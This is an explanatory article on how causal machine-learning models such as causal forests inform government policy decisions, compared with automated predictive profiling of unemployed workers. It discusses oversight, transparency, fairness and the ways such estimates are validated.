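# Overseeing causal models when a person makes the decision, compared with automated predictive systems

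## What is a causal estimate, and how does it differ from a prediction?

A predictive system forecasts an outcome, such as how long a person will stay out of work. A causal model estimates what an action would change, such as how much sooner that person would find a job if they took a training course. Governments use both. A forecast often triggers a decision automatically, as when a system sends a letter to anyone whose score is above a threshold. A causal estimate more often goes to an official, who compares it with other evidence before deciding what to do. Most of the critical writing on algorithms in government concerns prediction, and it is unclear how much of it applies when an official makes the decision using a causal estimate.

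Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, argue that when a policy-maker uses a causal model to make a decision, oversight should cover the joint decision of the policy-maker and the model. Understanding their argument requires some background in statistics and public administration.

### The treatment effect

Take one person and one programme. Write Y(1) for the outcome this person would have with the programme, and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have without it. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. The treatment effect is the difference between them:

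Y(1) − Y(0)

Here, "treatment" means anything an authority can choose to do or not do, such as offering a course, making a cash payment or raising the school leaving age.

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same jobseeker, who either takes the course this spring or does not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it separates causal models from predictive ones more sharply than any difference in technique. Anyone can check a forecast by waiting to see what happens, but waiting never reveals the second outcome needed to calculate a treatment effect. As Rehill and Biddle point out, real-world data therefore contain no true effects on which to train a model, and a good fit to fresh data is not enough to show that the estimates are right.

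Researchers get round the problem by comparing different people. If an office draws lots for places on a training course, the winners and losers are alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect of the course. Without a lottery, the researcher needs an argument that the untrained people's outcomes show what would have happened to the trained people without the course. A common argument is that, among people of the same age, schooling and work history, nothing else that affects finding a job influenced who got a place. Identification refers to the assumptions and study design that let a researcher interpret a difference in data as an effect. Researchers usually also assume that training one person does not change another person's outcome. This assumption fails if trained jobseekers merely take vacancies that untrained ones would have filled.

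A comparison of this sort gives an average treatment effect for everyone in the study. This average can hide differences between people, because a programme may help some greatly and others not at all. Researchers call such effects heterogeneous. Rehill and Biddle give the example of a vaccination campaign in an English-speaking country that has little effect on people who do not speak English. The average would not show this, but an estimate for that group would suggest more outreach. Some methods produce an estimate for each individual, but it is still an average over people with the same recorded characteristics, so two people with identical records get the same estimate even if they differ in ways that were not recorded.

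An invented example shows how much a prediction and a causal estimate can differ. The outcome is months of unemployment, so a negative effect is an improvement.

| | Months without training, Y(0) | Months with training, Y(1) | Treatment effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobseeker A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Jobseeker B | 6 | 3 | −3 |

An office with one training place and a perfect forecast of need gives the place to A, who faces ten months out of work against B's six. A causal estimate ranks B first, because the course would save B three months and A none. (The average effect for the pair is −1.5 months, which describes neither of them.)

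Suppose the office chooses by need and trains A. Ten months later, its records show that A, with training, was out of work for ten months and that B, without it, was out of work for six. Both forecasts were exactly right, so the system passes any test of accuracy, but the training place helped no one. Anyone who compares the trained with the untrained will also wrongly conclude that the course adds four months to unemployment.

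Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), who tested a statistical advice system on Swiss caseworkers, distinguish profiling from targeting in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. Profiling predicts only the outcome without a programme, and sends the people at highest risk to the most intensive services. Targeting estimates the outcome under each available programme and picks the best one for each client. Behncke and colleagues prefer targeting where an office offers a variety of programmes and where the risk of long unemployment does not closely track what the programmes achieve, and they cite earlier research that found no close link between the two. IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* describes similar evidence from a study of cash transfers in Kenya, in which choosing recipients by expected benefit, rather than by poverty alone, led to significantly better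 outcomes.

None of this shows that B deserves the place. In *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) warn against using a treatment effect, which is an empirical quantity, to settle who ought to get help, which is a question of justice. An official who learns that the course does nothing for people like A might reasonably look for a better course for them.

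### How a causal forest works

The pattern is easy to see with two jobseekers. A real evaluation has thousands of people and dozens of recorded characteristics, and there is usually little theory about which characteristics matter. The causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches the data for differences in effect without a starting hypothesis. Rehill and Biddle call it the most widely used method of its kind. It works in three steps.

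The forest begins by removing the influence of who gets treated. Two preliminary models use the recorded characteristics, one to predict each person's chance of receiving the training and the other to predict their outcome. The forest then works with the part of each person's treatment and outcome that those predictions do not account for. If the office mostly sent young graduates on the course, their head start in the job market should no longer appear as an effect of the course.

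Next, the method finds people who resemble each other. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over fifty or spent more than two years in their last job. The questions in an ordinary tree are chosen to best predict the outcome, while those in a causal tree are chosen to best separate people with large treatment effects from people with small ones. Small changes in the data can change a single tree a lot, so the method grows many trees, each on a random part of the sample. Two people count as similar if they often end up in the same final group.

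Then it averages. Each person in the data gets a rough effect score, which combines the one outcome that the researchers observed with the preliminary models' guess at the rest. For somebody with characteristics x, the estimate is a weighted average of all these scores:

estimated effect at x = Σ wᵢ(x) · Γᵢ

Here Γᵢ is the score of person i, and the weight wᵢ(x) increases with how often person i shares a final group with people who have characteristics x. A single score is far too noisy to use alone, but an average over many similar people can be informative.

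The preliminary models can only correct for what is in the records. If caseworkers pick their most motivated clients for the course and nobody records motivation, the estimated effect of training will include the effect of motivation, and more computing will not reveal the error. The method is also hard to interpret. An analyst can see what each coefficient in a linear regression contributes, but a typical causal forest has hundreds of thousands of parameters, according to Rehill and Biddle, and nobody can trace an estimate through all of them.

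### An automated predictive system: profiling the unemployed

The United States has run a large profiling system, Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, for three decades. A law of November 1993, whose text appears in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployed Worker Profiling*, requires every state to profile all new claimants of regular unemployment benefit, identify those who will probably use it up before finding work, and refer them to help with their job search. A book from the Upjohn Institute, an American employment research centre, describes the system as the country's first use of formal statistical models to target employment services.

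In the procedure the U.S. Department of Labor describes, the state collects data when a person files a claim. After the first payment, it excludes people who expect their old employer to call them back and people who find work through a union hiring hall. In most states, a model then computes the probability that each remaining claimant will exhaust their benefits. Washington State Employment Security Department's *Worker profiling and reemployment services* describes a typical model, a logistic regression (a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) that uses facts such as the claimant's industry. The computer lists claimants from the highest probability to the lowest. According to Behncke and colleagues, referral then proceeds automatically down the list until the places run out.

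Local staff mostly decide how many places there are, and an adviser assesses each claimant who turns up and draws up a plan. But the score determines who gets the letter, and a claimant who ignores it can lose benefits. The requirement is still in force. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Allotments and Operating Guidance* (2026) lets states meet it through a newer programme of reemployment services and eligibility checks, as nearly all now do. The department's *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Activity*, a paperwork filing from 2025, describes the selection of participants as an automated process.

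Oversight of a system like this usually covers its accuracy on cases its builders did not use, its error rates for different groups, the explanation affected people receive, and how they can appeal. Official rules on automated decisions have similar requirements. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells departments to assess impacts, be transparent, ensure quality, provide recourse and report publicly. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 White House memorandum, lists testing before deployment, monitoring for adverse impacts, human oversight and a means of appeal among the minimum practices for high-impact federal AI.

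Fresh cases matter for accuracy because a model can memorise the quirks of the data that its builders fed it, like a student who learns the answers to a mock exam. Claimants make such a test easy to run, since every one of them eventually exhausts their benefits or does not. Sullivan, Coffey and colleagues (2007), in *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, surveyed 53 state and territorial agencies, 46 of which used a statistical model, and measured how well 28 agencies' scores worked. In Arkansas 49.9% of all claimants exhausted their benefits. Among the 26,273 with the highest scores, the figure was 54.6%. On a scale where 0 means no better than drawing names at random and 1 means perfect prediction, that comes to 0.095:

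1 − (100 − 54.64) / (100 − 49.9) = 0.095

The same measure gave 0.010 for Iowa and 0.253 for New York. These models are weak, and seventeen agencies had never updated theirs.

Even here, the treatment effect can make a correct forecast look wrong. A claimant whom the model rightly marks as high-risk may get help and find a job as a result, so the forecast is recorded as an error. Sullivan and colleagues had to correct for this where the data allowed.

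The U.S. Department of Labor set out the federal rules on groups in *Unemployment Insurance Program Requirements for the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services System*, a 1994 letter to the states that the 2026 guidance still cites. The letter bans ten characteristics from the models, including age, race, sex and disability, and separately forbids discriminatory results. The ban on inputs is easier to enforce but less effective than it seems, because other variables can stand in for the banned ones, as a postcode can for race. To find out whether the results discriminate, somebody has to count how often, in each group, the model passes over people who go on to exhaust their benefits and how often it calls in people who would soon have found work anyway.

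This system gives claimants little explanation. The 1994 letter says the notice must tell them that the state has identified them as likely to need help, when and where to report, what information to bring, and that they may lose their benefits if they don't attend. The letter does not require the state to disclose the score or what raised it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* goes further and calls for a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made.

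Under the American rules, a claimant can appeal against losing benefits for not taking part, and can question whether services chosen for them personally are necessary. Oddly, the state need not let anyone contest the original referral to orientation and assessment, the only step decided by the score alone.

Written checks are not always carried out. *Reemployment Services* (2018), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Labor Department did not collect the information it needed to identify states with poorly performing models. The department has since built a monitoring tool. It also agreed to update its guidance on profiling methods and, as of April 2026, expected to publish the update in fiscal year 2027.

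### From an evaluation to a decision

A causal estimate usually enters government through an evaluation, a study of whether a programme worked, which is far removed from a decision about an individual claimant. Rehill and Biddle place evaluation within the policy cycle, a textbook model of Australian government that also fits other countries fairly well. After evaluation, officials identify issues, analyse policy, consider instruments (such as a subsidy or a regulation), consult those concerned and coordinate across government before somebody decides. Because of these five steps, Rehill and Biddle describe a causal model's power as indirect, in contrast to the direct power of a model whose output determines the decision.

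The cycle is an ideal. Rehill and Biddle cite a 2021 report by Britain's National Audit Office, which said that 8% of government spending was robustly evaluated and 64% was not evaluated at all. Despite the amount written about causal machine learning, in 2023 they could name only one case of its use in government, a study of student wellbeing and later results in high schools for the education authority of the Australian Capital Territory. There may have been others, because much government analysis is never published.

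Because the model is so far removed from the decision, Rehill and Biddle split transparency into two goals. One is usability, which means giving analysts and decision-makers enough transparency to learn from a model and judge how far to trust it. In the profiling system this hardly matters day to day, since the letters go out in the same order whether or not anyone in the office understands the score. An evaluation, however, has an effect only through its readers. Officials who see only the average of −1.5 months miss the most useful finding in the data, which is that people like A gain nothing.

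Accountability, in their sense, means transparency for the people a decision affects, so that they can question it and hold someone responsible. A claimant the profiling system selects can at least point to a score and a letter. If a ministry instead reads the training estimates and closes the course to people like A, A has no forecast to dispute or error rate to cite. To challenge the decision, A would have to find out which estimates the officials saw, how they interpreted them, and what else they weighed.

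## Why would a human decision-maker change what has to be checked?

An auditor who has the profiling model and the claimants' records can rerun the program and reproduce the list that determines who receives a letter. Rerunning the ministry's causal forest reproduces its estimate, but the ministry could have responded to that estimate by closing the course to people like A, designing a better one or changing nothing. To find out why it closed the course, an auditor also has to examine how officials made the decision.

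Rehill and Biddle build a general argument on this point, spread over their papers on transparency and fairness. In steps, it runs:

1. Governments mostly use causal models to inform decisions, and rarely let them make decisions.
2. An official interprets the model's output, adds other evidence "or at least common sense", and decides.
3. Oversight should examine whatever shaped the decision.

When an official makes a decision using a causal model, the model's transparency matters less for oversight than it would if the decision were automated, and the decision the official reaches with the model's help matters more.

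Governments use causal models to inform human decisions partly because of the questions they ask. A ministry may want to know whether a higher school leaving age would raise incomes later in life, which is a question about the whole population. In many policy areas, a government has neither the capacity nor the mandate to treat each citizen differently, even if a model could estimate the effect for each one. The true treatment effect can't be observed, even later, so somebody has to judge whether the study is believable before anyone acts on it.

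The official who reads an evaluation also has more to interpret than someone who reads a forecast. A loan officer with a credit score, or a judge with a risk score, usually acts on one prediction about one person, while the official has to draw conclusions from an approximate picture of how a whole programme works for many kinds of people.

Rehill and Biddle assume that oversight should examine whatever shaped the decision, which seems reasonable. But an official is harder to inspect than a model. An auditor can change one fact in A's record, rerun the forest and see how the estimate changes, but nobody can rerun last year's meeting with a page missing from the briefing. Rehill and Biddle concede that the person may be a "more impenetrable black-box" than the model, and that the joint decision may be just as daunting to understand. They are also cautious about how much less the model matters.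 In one passage, they give its transparency "similar or somewhat less importance" for oversight than in the predictive case.

The argument does not depend on the model being causal. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge that some predictive models only inform a person, and that a causal model could make decisions directly. They also describe all government use of machine learning as a joint decision in a weak sense, because somebody chose to delegate. Automated and human decisions differ in when people exercise their judgement. In the American profiling system, officials chose a model and set the number of places before any particular claimant applied, so an auditor can assess their choice of model by testing it. The officials who closed the course exercised their judgement after they received the estimates, so testing the forest does not assess that judgement.

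### The model still has to be open to inspection

Rehill and Biddle would still have a ministry explain the forest. Their transparency paper ends with two guidelines. A government should use causal machine learning only where it adds something a simpler method would miss, for instance where there is little theory about who gains from a programme. A causal model should also meet the transparency standards that people expect of predictive machine learning or of traditional causal modelling in government.

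The second guideline appears to conflict with the claim that the causal model's transparency matters less. The two are compatible if the claim is about what explains a particular decision and the guideline is about what a government should be able to produce when asked. But a ministry that accepts both still has to document the model as thoroughly as it would a profiling system, and it has to account for the meeting as well.

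Rehill and Biddle also argue that people who use a causal model need to understand it better than users of a predictive system need to understand theirs. In their view, an analyst must be able to challenge every step from the data to the estimate. The decision-maker must understand enough to catch flaws the analyst missed and decide how much weight to give the evidence, much as a good official knows what to ask a human expert. This includes some understanding of how the method works, as well as what the finished model contains. For example, an official who understands the method will think to ask whether caseworkers sent their most motivated clients on the course.

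Rehill (2025), in *Essays on public policy evaluation with the causal forest*, goes further, arguing that usability is much more of a concern than accountability in policy evaluation. That ranking makes sense for an evaluator, but it is less reassuring for A, who never reads the evaluation and only learns that the course has closed.

### Repair or exclusion

Rehill and Biddle's fairness paper gives an example of a programme that helps a linguistic minority less than other people, which shows the difference a human reader can make. To use invented numbers, a training course might shorten unemployment by three months for most people but by only half a month for speakers of a minority language, because the instructor teaches in the majority language. An official who reads this could hire an interpreter. An automated rule using the same model and estimates, but admitting only people whose estimated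 saving is at least one month, would exclude the minority because the course already serves them badly.

The check has to change too. With the rule, an auditor can count how many people from each group get in. The field of AI fairness offers ways to adjust a model so that groups fare more equally. Rehill and Biddle accept these adjustments when a model directly controls the decision, as in policy learning, where a program computes the eligibility rule from the estimated effects. But if an analyst makes the same adjustment to the estimates the official reads, the gap between three months and half a month shrinks or disappears, and the official no longer has a reason to hire an interpreter.

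For models with indirect power, Rehill and Biddle therefore define a fair model as one that gives the decision-maker the accurate information needed to judge correctly which policy would be just. By this definition, a model's fairness depends on whether it shows the language gap, not on what the decision-maker does next.

Rehill and Biddle describe three ways that a decision an official makes with the help of a causal model can be unfair. The analysts may have modelled the effects badly. The structure of the model may push the official towards an unfair choice. Or the official may be very well informed and still choose unjustly. They set this last case aside because they think a regression method should not be used to second-guess its user's values.

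The influence of a model's structure is the least obvious of these. A causal forest searches for differences between people, so an official who reads its results sees a lot of differences. That may encourage the official to restrict a programme they would otherwise have left open to everyone, even if the differences are too small to matter. The estimates don't account for the usual arguments for open programmes, such as less stigma, simpler administration and wider public support. The forest also leaves out the error in its preliminary models, so small differences look more certain than they are. Rehill and Biddle raised this worry in 2023 but had no evidence either way on whether it happens in practice.

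A person can ask why an effect is low, which a cut-off cannot do, and the answer is often outside the model. In Niger, researchers found that a payment to extremely poor people did more good when it arrived by mobile phone than as cash, but the study covered only places with a phone signal. Rehill and Biddle point out that if the government had extended the scheme to remote areas, people there would have benefited less because they were already worse off in another way. They also cite an example in which men seem to gain more than women from vocational training, but the men mostly train for trades and the women for lower-paid service jobs. Men and women are then receiving different treatments under one name, so it would be a mistake to conclude that women benefit less from training. Human involvement doesn't guarantee a kinder response, however. Rehill and Biddle mention studies that use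 causal forests to decide who should receive a "nudge", a light prompt to change behaviour, and that leave out people for whom the expected benefit is positive but small.

An auditor of the joint decision would want to know whether the official saw the language gap, whether anybody looked for its cause, and what they did about it. Rehill and Biddle's definition of fairness covers only the first question. Under that definition, the model is fair even if the official understands that the course fails the minority and closes it to them to save money. Somebody else has to object to that decision, and the people in the best position to do so are those who lost their places on the course. To object, they need accountability, which a fair model does not provide.

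### When the official saw only a summary

When an official makes the decision, the model might affect the world only through what the official understood of it. Rehill and Biddle argue that, in that case, anyone who wants to account for the decision needs to know only that much of the model, because the rest had no influence.

Their example is the best linear projection, a simple summary that analysts often produce from a causal forest. The analyst takes each person's effect score Γᵢ, chooses a characteristic xᵢ such as age, and finds the straight line that fits the scores most closely:

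Γᵢ ≈ a + b · xᵢ

The slope b is the change in the estimated effect for each step up in age. Anyone who knows ordinary regression can read the result and test whether the slope differs from zero. Rehill and Biddle use such a projection in their study of how much education adds to Australian incomes. They argue that if an official based a decision on the projection alone, the forest behind it would be "essentially irrelevant for accountability".

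An invented example shows where this works and where it fails. A course adds four months of employment for young people, none for middle-aged people and four months for old people. Each group has 1,000 jobseekers, and the analyst codes age as −1, 0 and 1.

| Age group | x | True effect, in months of work | Effect according to the projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | −1 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Middle-aged | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
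| Old | 1 | 4 | 2.67 |

Because the groups are equal in size and the codes average zero, the slope is easy to calculate:

b = [(−1 × 4) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 4)] / [(−1)² + 0² + 1²] = 0 / 2 = 0

The line is flat at the average effect of 8/3 (about 2.67) months, so the official concludes that age makes no difference and gives out the 2,000 available places by lottery. On average, the course then adds about 5,333 months of work, compared with 8,000 if the places had gone to the young and the old. About 667 places go to middle-aged people, who gain nothing from the course, instead of to people who would each have gained four months.

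Rehill and Biddle are right that an auditor who wants to know why the official held a lottery needs only the projection. Its slope was zero, the official read it correctly, and a lottery was a reasonable response. But a middle-aged jobseeker who spent a spring on the course without benefit will want to know whether the lottery was a good decision. The projection can't answer that, because it misled the official, so the auditor has to examine the forest, or at least the average effect in each age group.

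The claim therefore holds only for explaining a decision, not for judging one. Rehill and Biddle come close to this point when they warn that effects can vary a great deal in a non-linear way and still produce slopes near zero. Their definition of fairness leads to the same conclusion, because it depends on whether the official had an accurate picture, and nobody can determine that by looking only at the picture.

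The auditor may not need the whole forest, though, since a table of three averages would have been enough here. The analyst could also have kept the linear projection and entered age as three categories instead of one number, and it would have returned 4, 0 and 4 exactly. The mistake was in how the analyst coded age, and an auditor would not find it by studying the forest or the official's reasoning. If caseworkers had picked only the most motivated young people for the course, the figure of four months for the young would itself be wrong, and the auditor would have to examine the design of the study.

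### Why better understanding can make accountability harder

If an official relied on one slope, the evidence behind the decision fits on one line. The analyst might then build a better tool that shows the effect of the course by three age groups, four levels of schooling, ten industries, and town or country, which makes 240 groups. The official browses the results for an afternoon, notices that the course seems useless for middle-aged factory workers in the countryside, and closes it to them. This may well be a better decision than the lottery, but it is much harder for a factory worker to challenge. The worker would have to find out which of the 240 groups the official looked at, which patterns the official took to be real effects of age or industry, and which patterns the official ignored.

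Rehill and Biddle describe usability and accountability as potentially adversarial because officials can use only the evidence they understand. A tool that helps them understand more of a model therefore means that more of it can influence the decision, and an outsider has more to reconstruct. If officials act on complicated patterns, the methods for holding them to account must be able to explain those patterns.

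The two goals do conflict over the work of reconstruction, but they also support each other, because an official who understands the evidence can give reasons for a decision and answer questions about them. The official who held the lottery could say only that the slope was zero. Rehill and Biddle themselves insist that governments must know enough about their models to answer for the decisions they base on them. If a ministry showed its officials only slopes, its audits would be very short, but it would make worse decisions.

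### Do governments let causal models decide?

All of this assumes that a person reads the causal model's estimates and then makes the decision. Rehill and Biddle knew of no government that acted automatically on causal estimates when they wrote, and they did not think any government should. Firms already did. Some use "uplift models", which estimate how much a discount would change each customer's behaviour, to decide who gets one. The technique itself doesn't require a person to read the estimates, so the assumption holds only if governments have kept someone in that role.

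The best-documented government user of causal machine learning is Canada's federal employment department, Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC). Its researchers were at work before Rehill and Biddle published their papers, so the single Australian case Rehill and Biddle could name was already an undercount. In *Heterogeneous causal effects of labour market programs*, Handouyahia, Awad and colleagues applied a causal machine-learning method to linked records of people who took skills training between 2010 and 2017. In ESDC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus Exploratory Evaluation Study on Selected Labour Market Programs* (2023), evaluators used a modified causal forest, a variant that estimates effects for individuals, groups and the whole population together, to study how the effects of two employment programmes differed by sex in combination with age, disability, immigration and other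 characteristics.

Some of the differences were large. According to the Government of Canada's *Summary* of the study, wage subsidies raised the earnings of men who had recently immigrated by $2,577, compared with an average of $937 across participants. Most of the differences between women and men were not statistically significant. The evaluators thought such findings could inform decisions about allocating resources among programmes. They also called for interviews and other qualitative research into why certain groups benefited less. As with the language gap, both responses are possible. A department that reallocates money according to the estimates may take it from people whom a programme serves badly, whereas interviewing those people may show what to repair.

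Use of the method is growing. In ESDC's *Cost-benefit analysis for labour market programs* (2026), a presentation from February, the department's evaluators say they have started using the modified causal forest after years of relying on older techniques, mainly matching participants with similar non-participants. They also taught the method in a workshop that month. The workshop slides, the Evaluation Directorate's *A Practical Guide to Implement Modified Causal Forests* (2026), work through an example of a training course with made-up data and show roughly how many different pictures an official might receive.

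In the example, the course raises participants' later earnings by 662 on average, but 17% of participants end up worse off. The analysts sort people into three clusters. The cluster that loses most, about 1,035 each, consists entirely of men, nearly all in their thirties, while the cluster that gains most is mainly women aged 40 to 50. The analysts also compare groups. People from outside Europe gain 140 more than the average participant, but this difference falls to 63 and is no longer statistically significant once the groups are balanced on their other characteristics. For women, the same adjustment increases the difference from 566 to 700. Whether an official thinks nationality matters will therefore depend on which comparison they see.

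The official may also never see the weakest part of the analysis. In an early step, the Evaluation Directorate assumes that the analysts have accounted for everything that influenced both participation and earnings because the data contain many characteristics, but the number of characteristics doesn't establish that. In the 2023 study, ESDC was more careful and acknowledged that participants and non-participants might have differed in ability, health or motivation. An audit limited to what the official was shown would probably miss the problem.

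Another ESDC evaluation, of a fund that helps people with disabilities find work, shows more clearly what happens after the estimates are ready. *Estimating the Net Impact of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities*, by Handouyahia, Rikhi and colleagues, uses matching instead of a causal forest, but the route from estimate to decision is much the same. The evaluators first convert the estimated effects into money, which requires further assumptions, such as that each dollar of programme spending costs society another 20 cents because of the taxes needed to raise it. ESDC reports that a dollar spent on the fund yields a net return to society of $1.31 over ten years. One of the fund's services, employment assistance, returns only 56 cents in benefits for each dollar of cost and would need more than fifteen years to pay for itself.

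A rule that closed every service with benefits below its costs would have ended employment assistance, but the evaluators did not recommend closing it. According to the Government of Canada's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities* (2025), they advised the department to look for ways to give more support to participants with complex barriers to work and to simplify funding applications. ESDC's briefing note *Evaluation of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities* (2025), marked "For Decision", went to a senior associate deputy minister in December 2025.

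Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026), a paper on finding differences in treatment effects, involved researchers from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Ghana's government helped to carry out the evaluation it drew on, which covered a Ghanaian cash transfer programme. The research might inform officials, but it does not decide anyone's payments. A proposal from Pakistan, *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2024), comes closer to deciding individual cases. It would choose which taxpayers to audit based on the estimated effects of an audit on each person, including the tax they would pay in later years and the burden on them. Farooq works for Pakistan's Federal Board of Revenue, which could in principle adopt the method, but there is no public sign that it has.

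No government is known to let a causal model decide individual cases by itself. This fits Rehill and Biddle's premise, but the evidence comes mostly from one unusually open department, and a tax authority that chose its audits this way would have good reasons not to disclose it. Causal estimates can also reach people outside the policy cycle. Behncke and colleagues ran a Swiss trial in which the estimates went directly to caseworkers, who were each choosing a programme for one client.

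## What can inspecting the causal model show?

Officials and caseworkers who receive a causal estimate rely on someone else to have checked it. Analysts cannot check a causal model as they would a forecast, by waiting to see what happens, and the methods they use instead miss some of the most serious errors.

### Why there is no answer key

Jobseeker B would be out of work for six months without the training course and three months with it. B takes the course, and the office's records show three months of unemployment. One model estimates that the course saved B three months, and another estimates that it saved B one. Both estimates fit the records, because they differ only in how long B would have been unemployed without the course, which the records can't show once B has taken it.

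This makes it hard to choose between models in the first place. Someone building a predictive system can try fifty versions and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on fresh cases. The nearest substitute for a causal forest is a measure called the R-loss:

R-loss = average of [ (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − e(xᵢ)) · τ(xᵢ) ]²

Here Yᵢ is a person's outcome, Wᵢ is their treatment, m and e are the preliminary models' predictions of the outcome and the treatment, and τ is the estimated effect. If the estimated effects are right, the unexpected part of the treatment should account for as much as possible of the unexpected part of the outcome. But most of the unexpected part of someone's income or time out of work has nothing to do with the treatment, so good and bad estimates can have almost the same R-loss. The R-loss also depends on m and e, which may be wrong.

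Analysts can use an experiment to check whether the model's predictions are right on average. If an office assigned places on the course by lottery, an analyst can take everyone with a predicted gain of about three months and check whether the lottery winners in that group found work about three months sooner, on average, than the losers. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) offers formal tests of whether predicted effects match actual effects on average. These tests can easily miss an error when the predictions are only slightly off, and a model that passes may still be wrong about individuals.

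Without an experiment, even a check on averages can mislead. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) discusses estimating the benefit of proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, by predicting how the patients who received it would have fared with ordinary photon therapy. Researchers can test these predictions on patients who did receive photon therapy, but passing this test doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, because the proton patients may differ systematically.

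For this reason, many researchers try to refute their own estimates. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of energy efficiency measures, does so on the grounds that causal inference has no all-purpose test like those for predictive models. Each attempt that an estimate survives makes it more credible, but no number of attempts can prove it right.

### Checking a real study

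Rehill and Biddle tried the available checks on a study of how much an extra year of education adds to an Australian's annual income, a question that would matter to a government considering raising the school leaving age. They fitted a causal forest of 50,000 trees to data on 15,360 people from a 2021–22 national household survey, using 34 variables describing their backgrounds. The estimate was $5,753 a year for each additional year of education, with a standard error of $316. If sampling error were the only error, the true figure would probably lie between about $5,130 and $6,370.

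It isn't the only source of error, and Rehill and Biddle present the study as a demonstration of the method, not as a serious estimate. They changed the question for the journal version, where they compare 7,874 people who had either earned a bachelor's degree or only completed high school. They estimate that the degree adds $20,455 a year, with a standard error of $2,001.

The most important check is whether the study design supports a causal reading, and no software can do it. Because education was not randomly assigned, Rehill and Biddle compare people from similar backgrounds who studied for different lengths of time. They have to assume that nothing outside their 34 variables influenced both schooling and income, but they admit that the data, which mostly concern family background, probably lack some important causes. They also consider their design less convincing than that of Leigh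 and Ryan's 2008 study of the same question. That study used natural experiments, in which circumstances outside people's control lead some of them to get more schooling than others.

The weaker design, which relies on recorded characteristics instead of an experiment, is also the most common. In *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?*, Rehill (2024) reviewed 133 peer-reviewed papers and found that 72 used this design, while 54 used experiments. Rehill worries that some researchers trust powerful algorithms to make up for missing data. He thinks the design can work with hospital records, which contain almost everything a doctor considers when choosing a treatment. But he says machine learning won't identify the effect of job training if the evaluation has few facts about people before the course and no measure of their psychology.

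Next, an analyst can check whether treated and untreated people are comparable. If an office sent every graduate under 25 on the training course, the data contain no untrained graduates of that age, and any estimate for that group is a guess based on other people. The usual test is to plot each person's predicted chance of treatment and look for values close to zero or one. Only 23 of the 133 papers reported such a test. Rehill adds that treated and untreated people must be comparable within every group the evaluation reports.

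An analyst must also exclude from the preliminary models any variable that the treatment affects. Education raises income partly by getting people into better jobs, so comparing people with the same job would hide some of the effect. The survey had almost 7,000 variables, and Rehill and Biddle rejected nearly all of them, mostly because the survey records people's circumstances years after they left education.

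Even so, the list of variables in the paper's appendix includes the age at which a person retired or intends to retire and the number of years since they left full-time education, both of which depend on how long the person studied. The second is especially damaging because anyone who knows a person's date of birth and years since education can nearly work out the treatment. Of two people born on the same day, the one who studied for four years longer has been out of education for four years less. Neither variable appears in the paper's main results table, and they may be left over from an earlier version of the model. A third variable, the age at which a person first left home, does appear there and is also doubtful, since many people leave home to study. A reader can spot these problems from the list alone, without using statistics.

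Leaving variables out can also remove useful information. The number of children a woman has might help explain why she gains less from education. Rehill and Biddle say this variable could legitimately be used in the final forest, which describes how effects differ, but not in the preliminary models. One of their two software packages could not handle separate variable lists for the two stages, so they left the number of children out altogether.

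### How strong would a missing cause have to be?

Nobody can test for a cause that is missing from the data, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the simplest case, the error is the product of two numbers:

error in the estimate = γ · δ

Here γ is the effect of the missing cause on income, and δ is how much more common that cause becomes with each extra year of education, among people with the same recorded background.

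Rehill and Biddle's estimate can illustrate such a calculation, though they do not report one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the missing cause is ambition, and that ambitious people earn $30,000 a year more than equally educated people without it. For ambition to account for the whole $5,753, δ would have to be 5,753 / 30,000, or about 0.19. The share of ambitious people would then have to rise by 19 percentage points with every year of education, for instance from 10% of people with ten years to 87% of people with fourteen, which seems unlikely. To account for half the estimate, the share would only have to rise from 10% to 48%, which is easier to believe.

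Estimated differences between groups are more easily biased. If ambition were more closely tied to schooling among men than among women, men would seem to gain more from education even if the true effect were the same for both. Rehill suggests that researchers do more to bound errors from missing causes, but says it is hard to know how to extend methods designed for one average to thousands or millions of individual estimates.

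### Placebo tests

In a placebo test, researchers look for an effect where there cannot be one. Rehill and Biddle ran two. In one, they shuffled years of education at random among the people in the survey and repeated the analysis. Another person's schooling can't affect your income and, as expected, the estimate fell to $9 (standard error $256). In the other, they shuffled incomes instead, and the estimate was −$716 (standard error $535).

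The result of −$716 is less than one and a half standard errors from zero, so chance could easily produce it. But it is about an eighth the size of the main estimate. When Rehill and Biddle broke the results down by education and income, they also found signs that the preliminary model of people's education was not working well. Oddly, they then say that the effect seems well identified.

The tests can't support that conclusion because they can't reveal a missing cause. Shuffling education breaks its link with everything else, including ambition. If ambitious people both study longer and earn more, the estimate from the real data is too high, but the estimate from the shuffled data will still be close to zero. The tests can, however, expose a badly fitting preliminary model.

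A more demanding test keeps the real treatment and replaces the outcome with one the treatment could not have affected. If a training course appears to raise people's earnings in the year before it started, the people who took it already differed from those who did not. Rehill found that 18 of the 133 papers used a placebo test, a count that covers tests with shuffled data and tests with unrelated outcomes.

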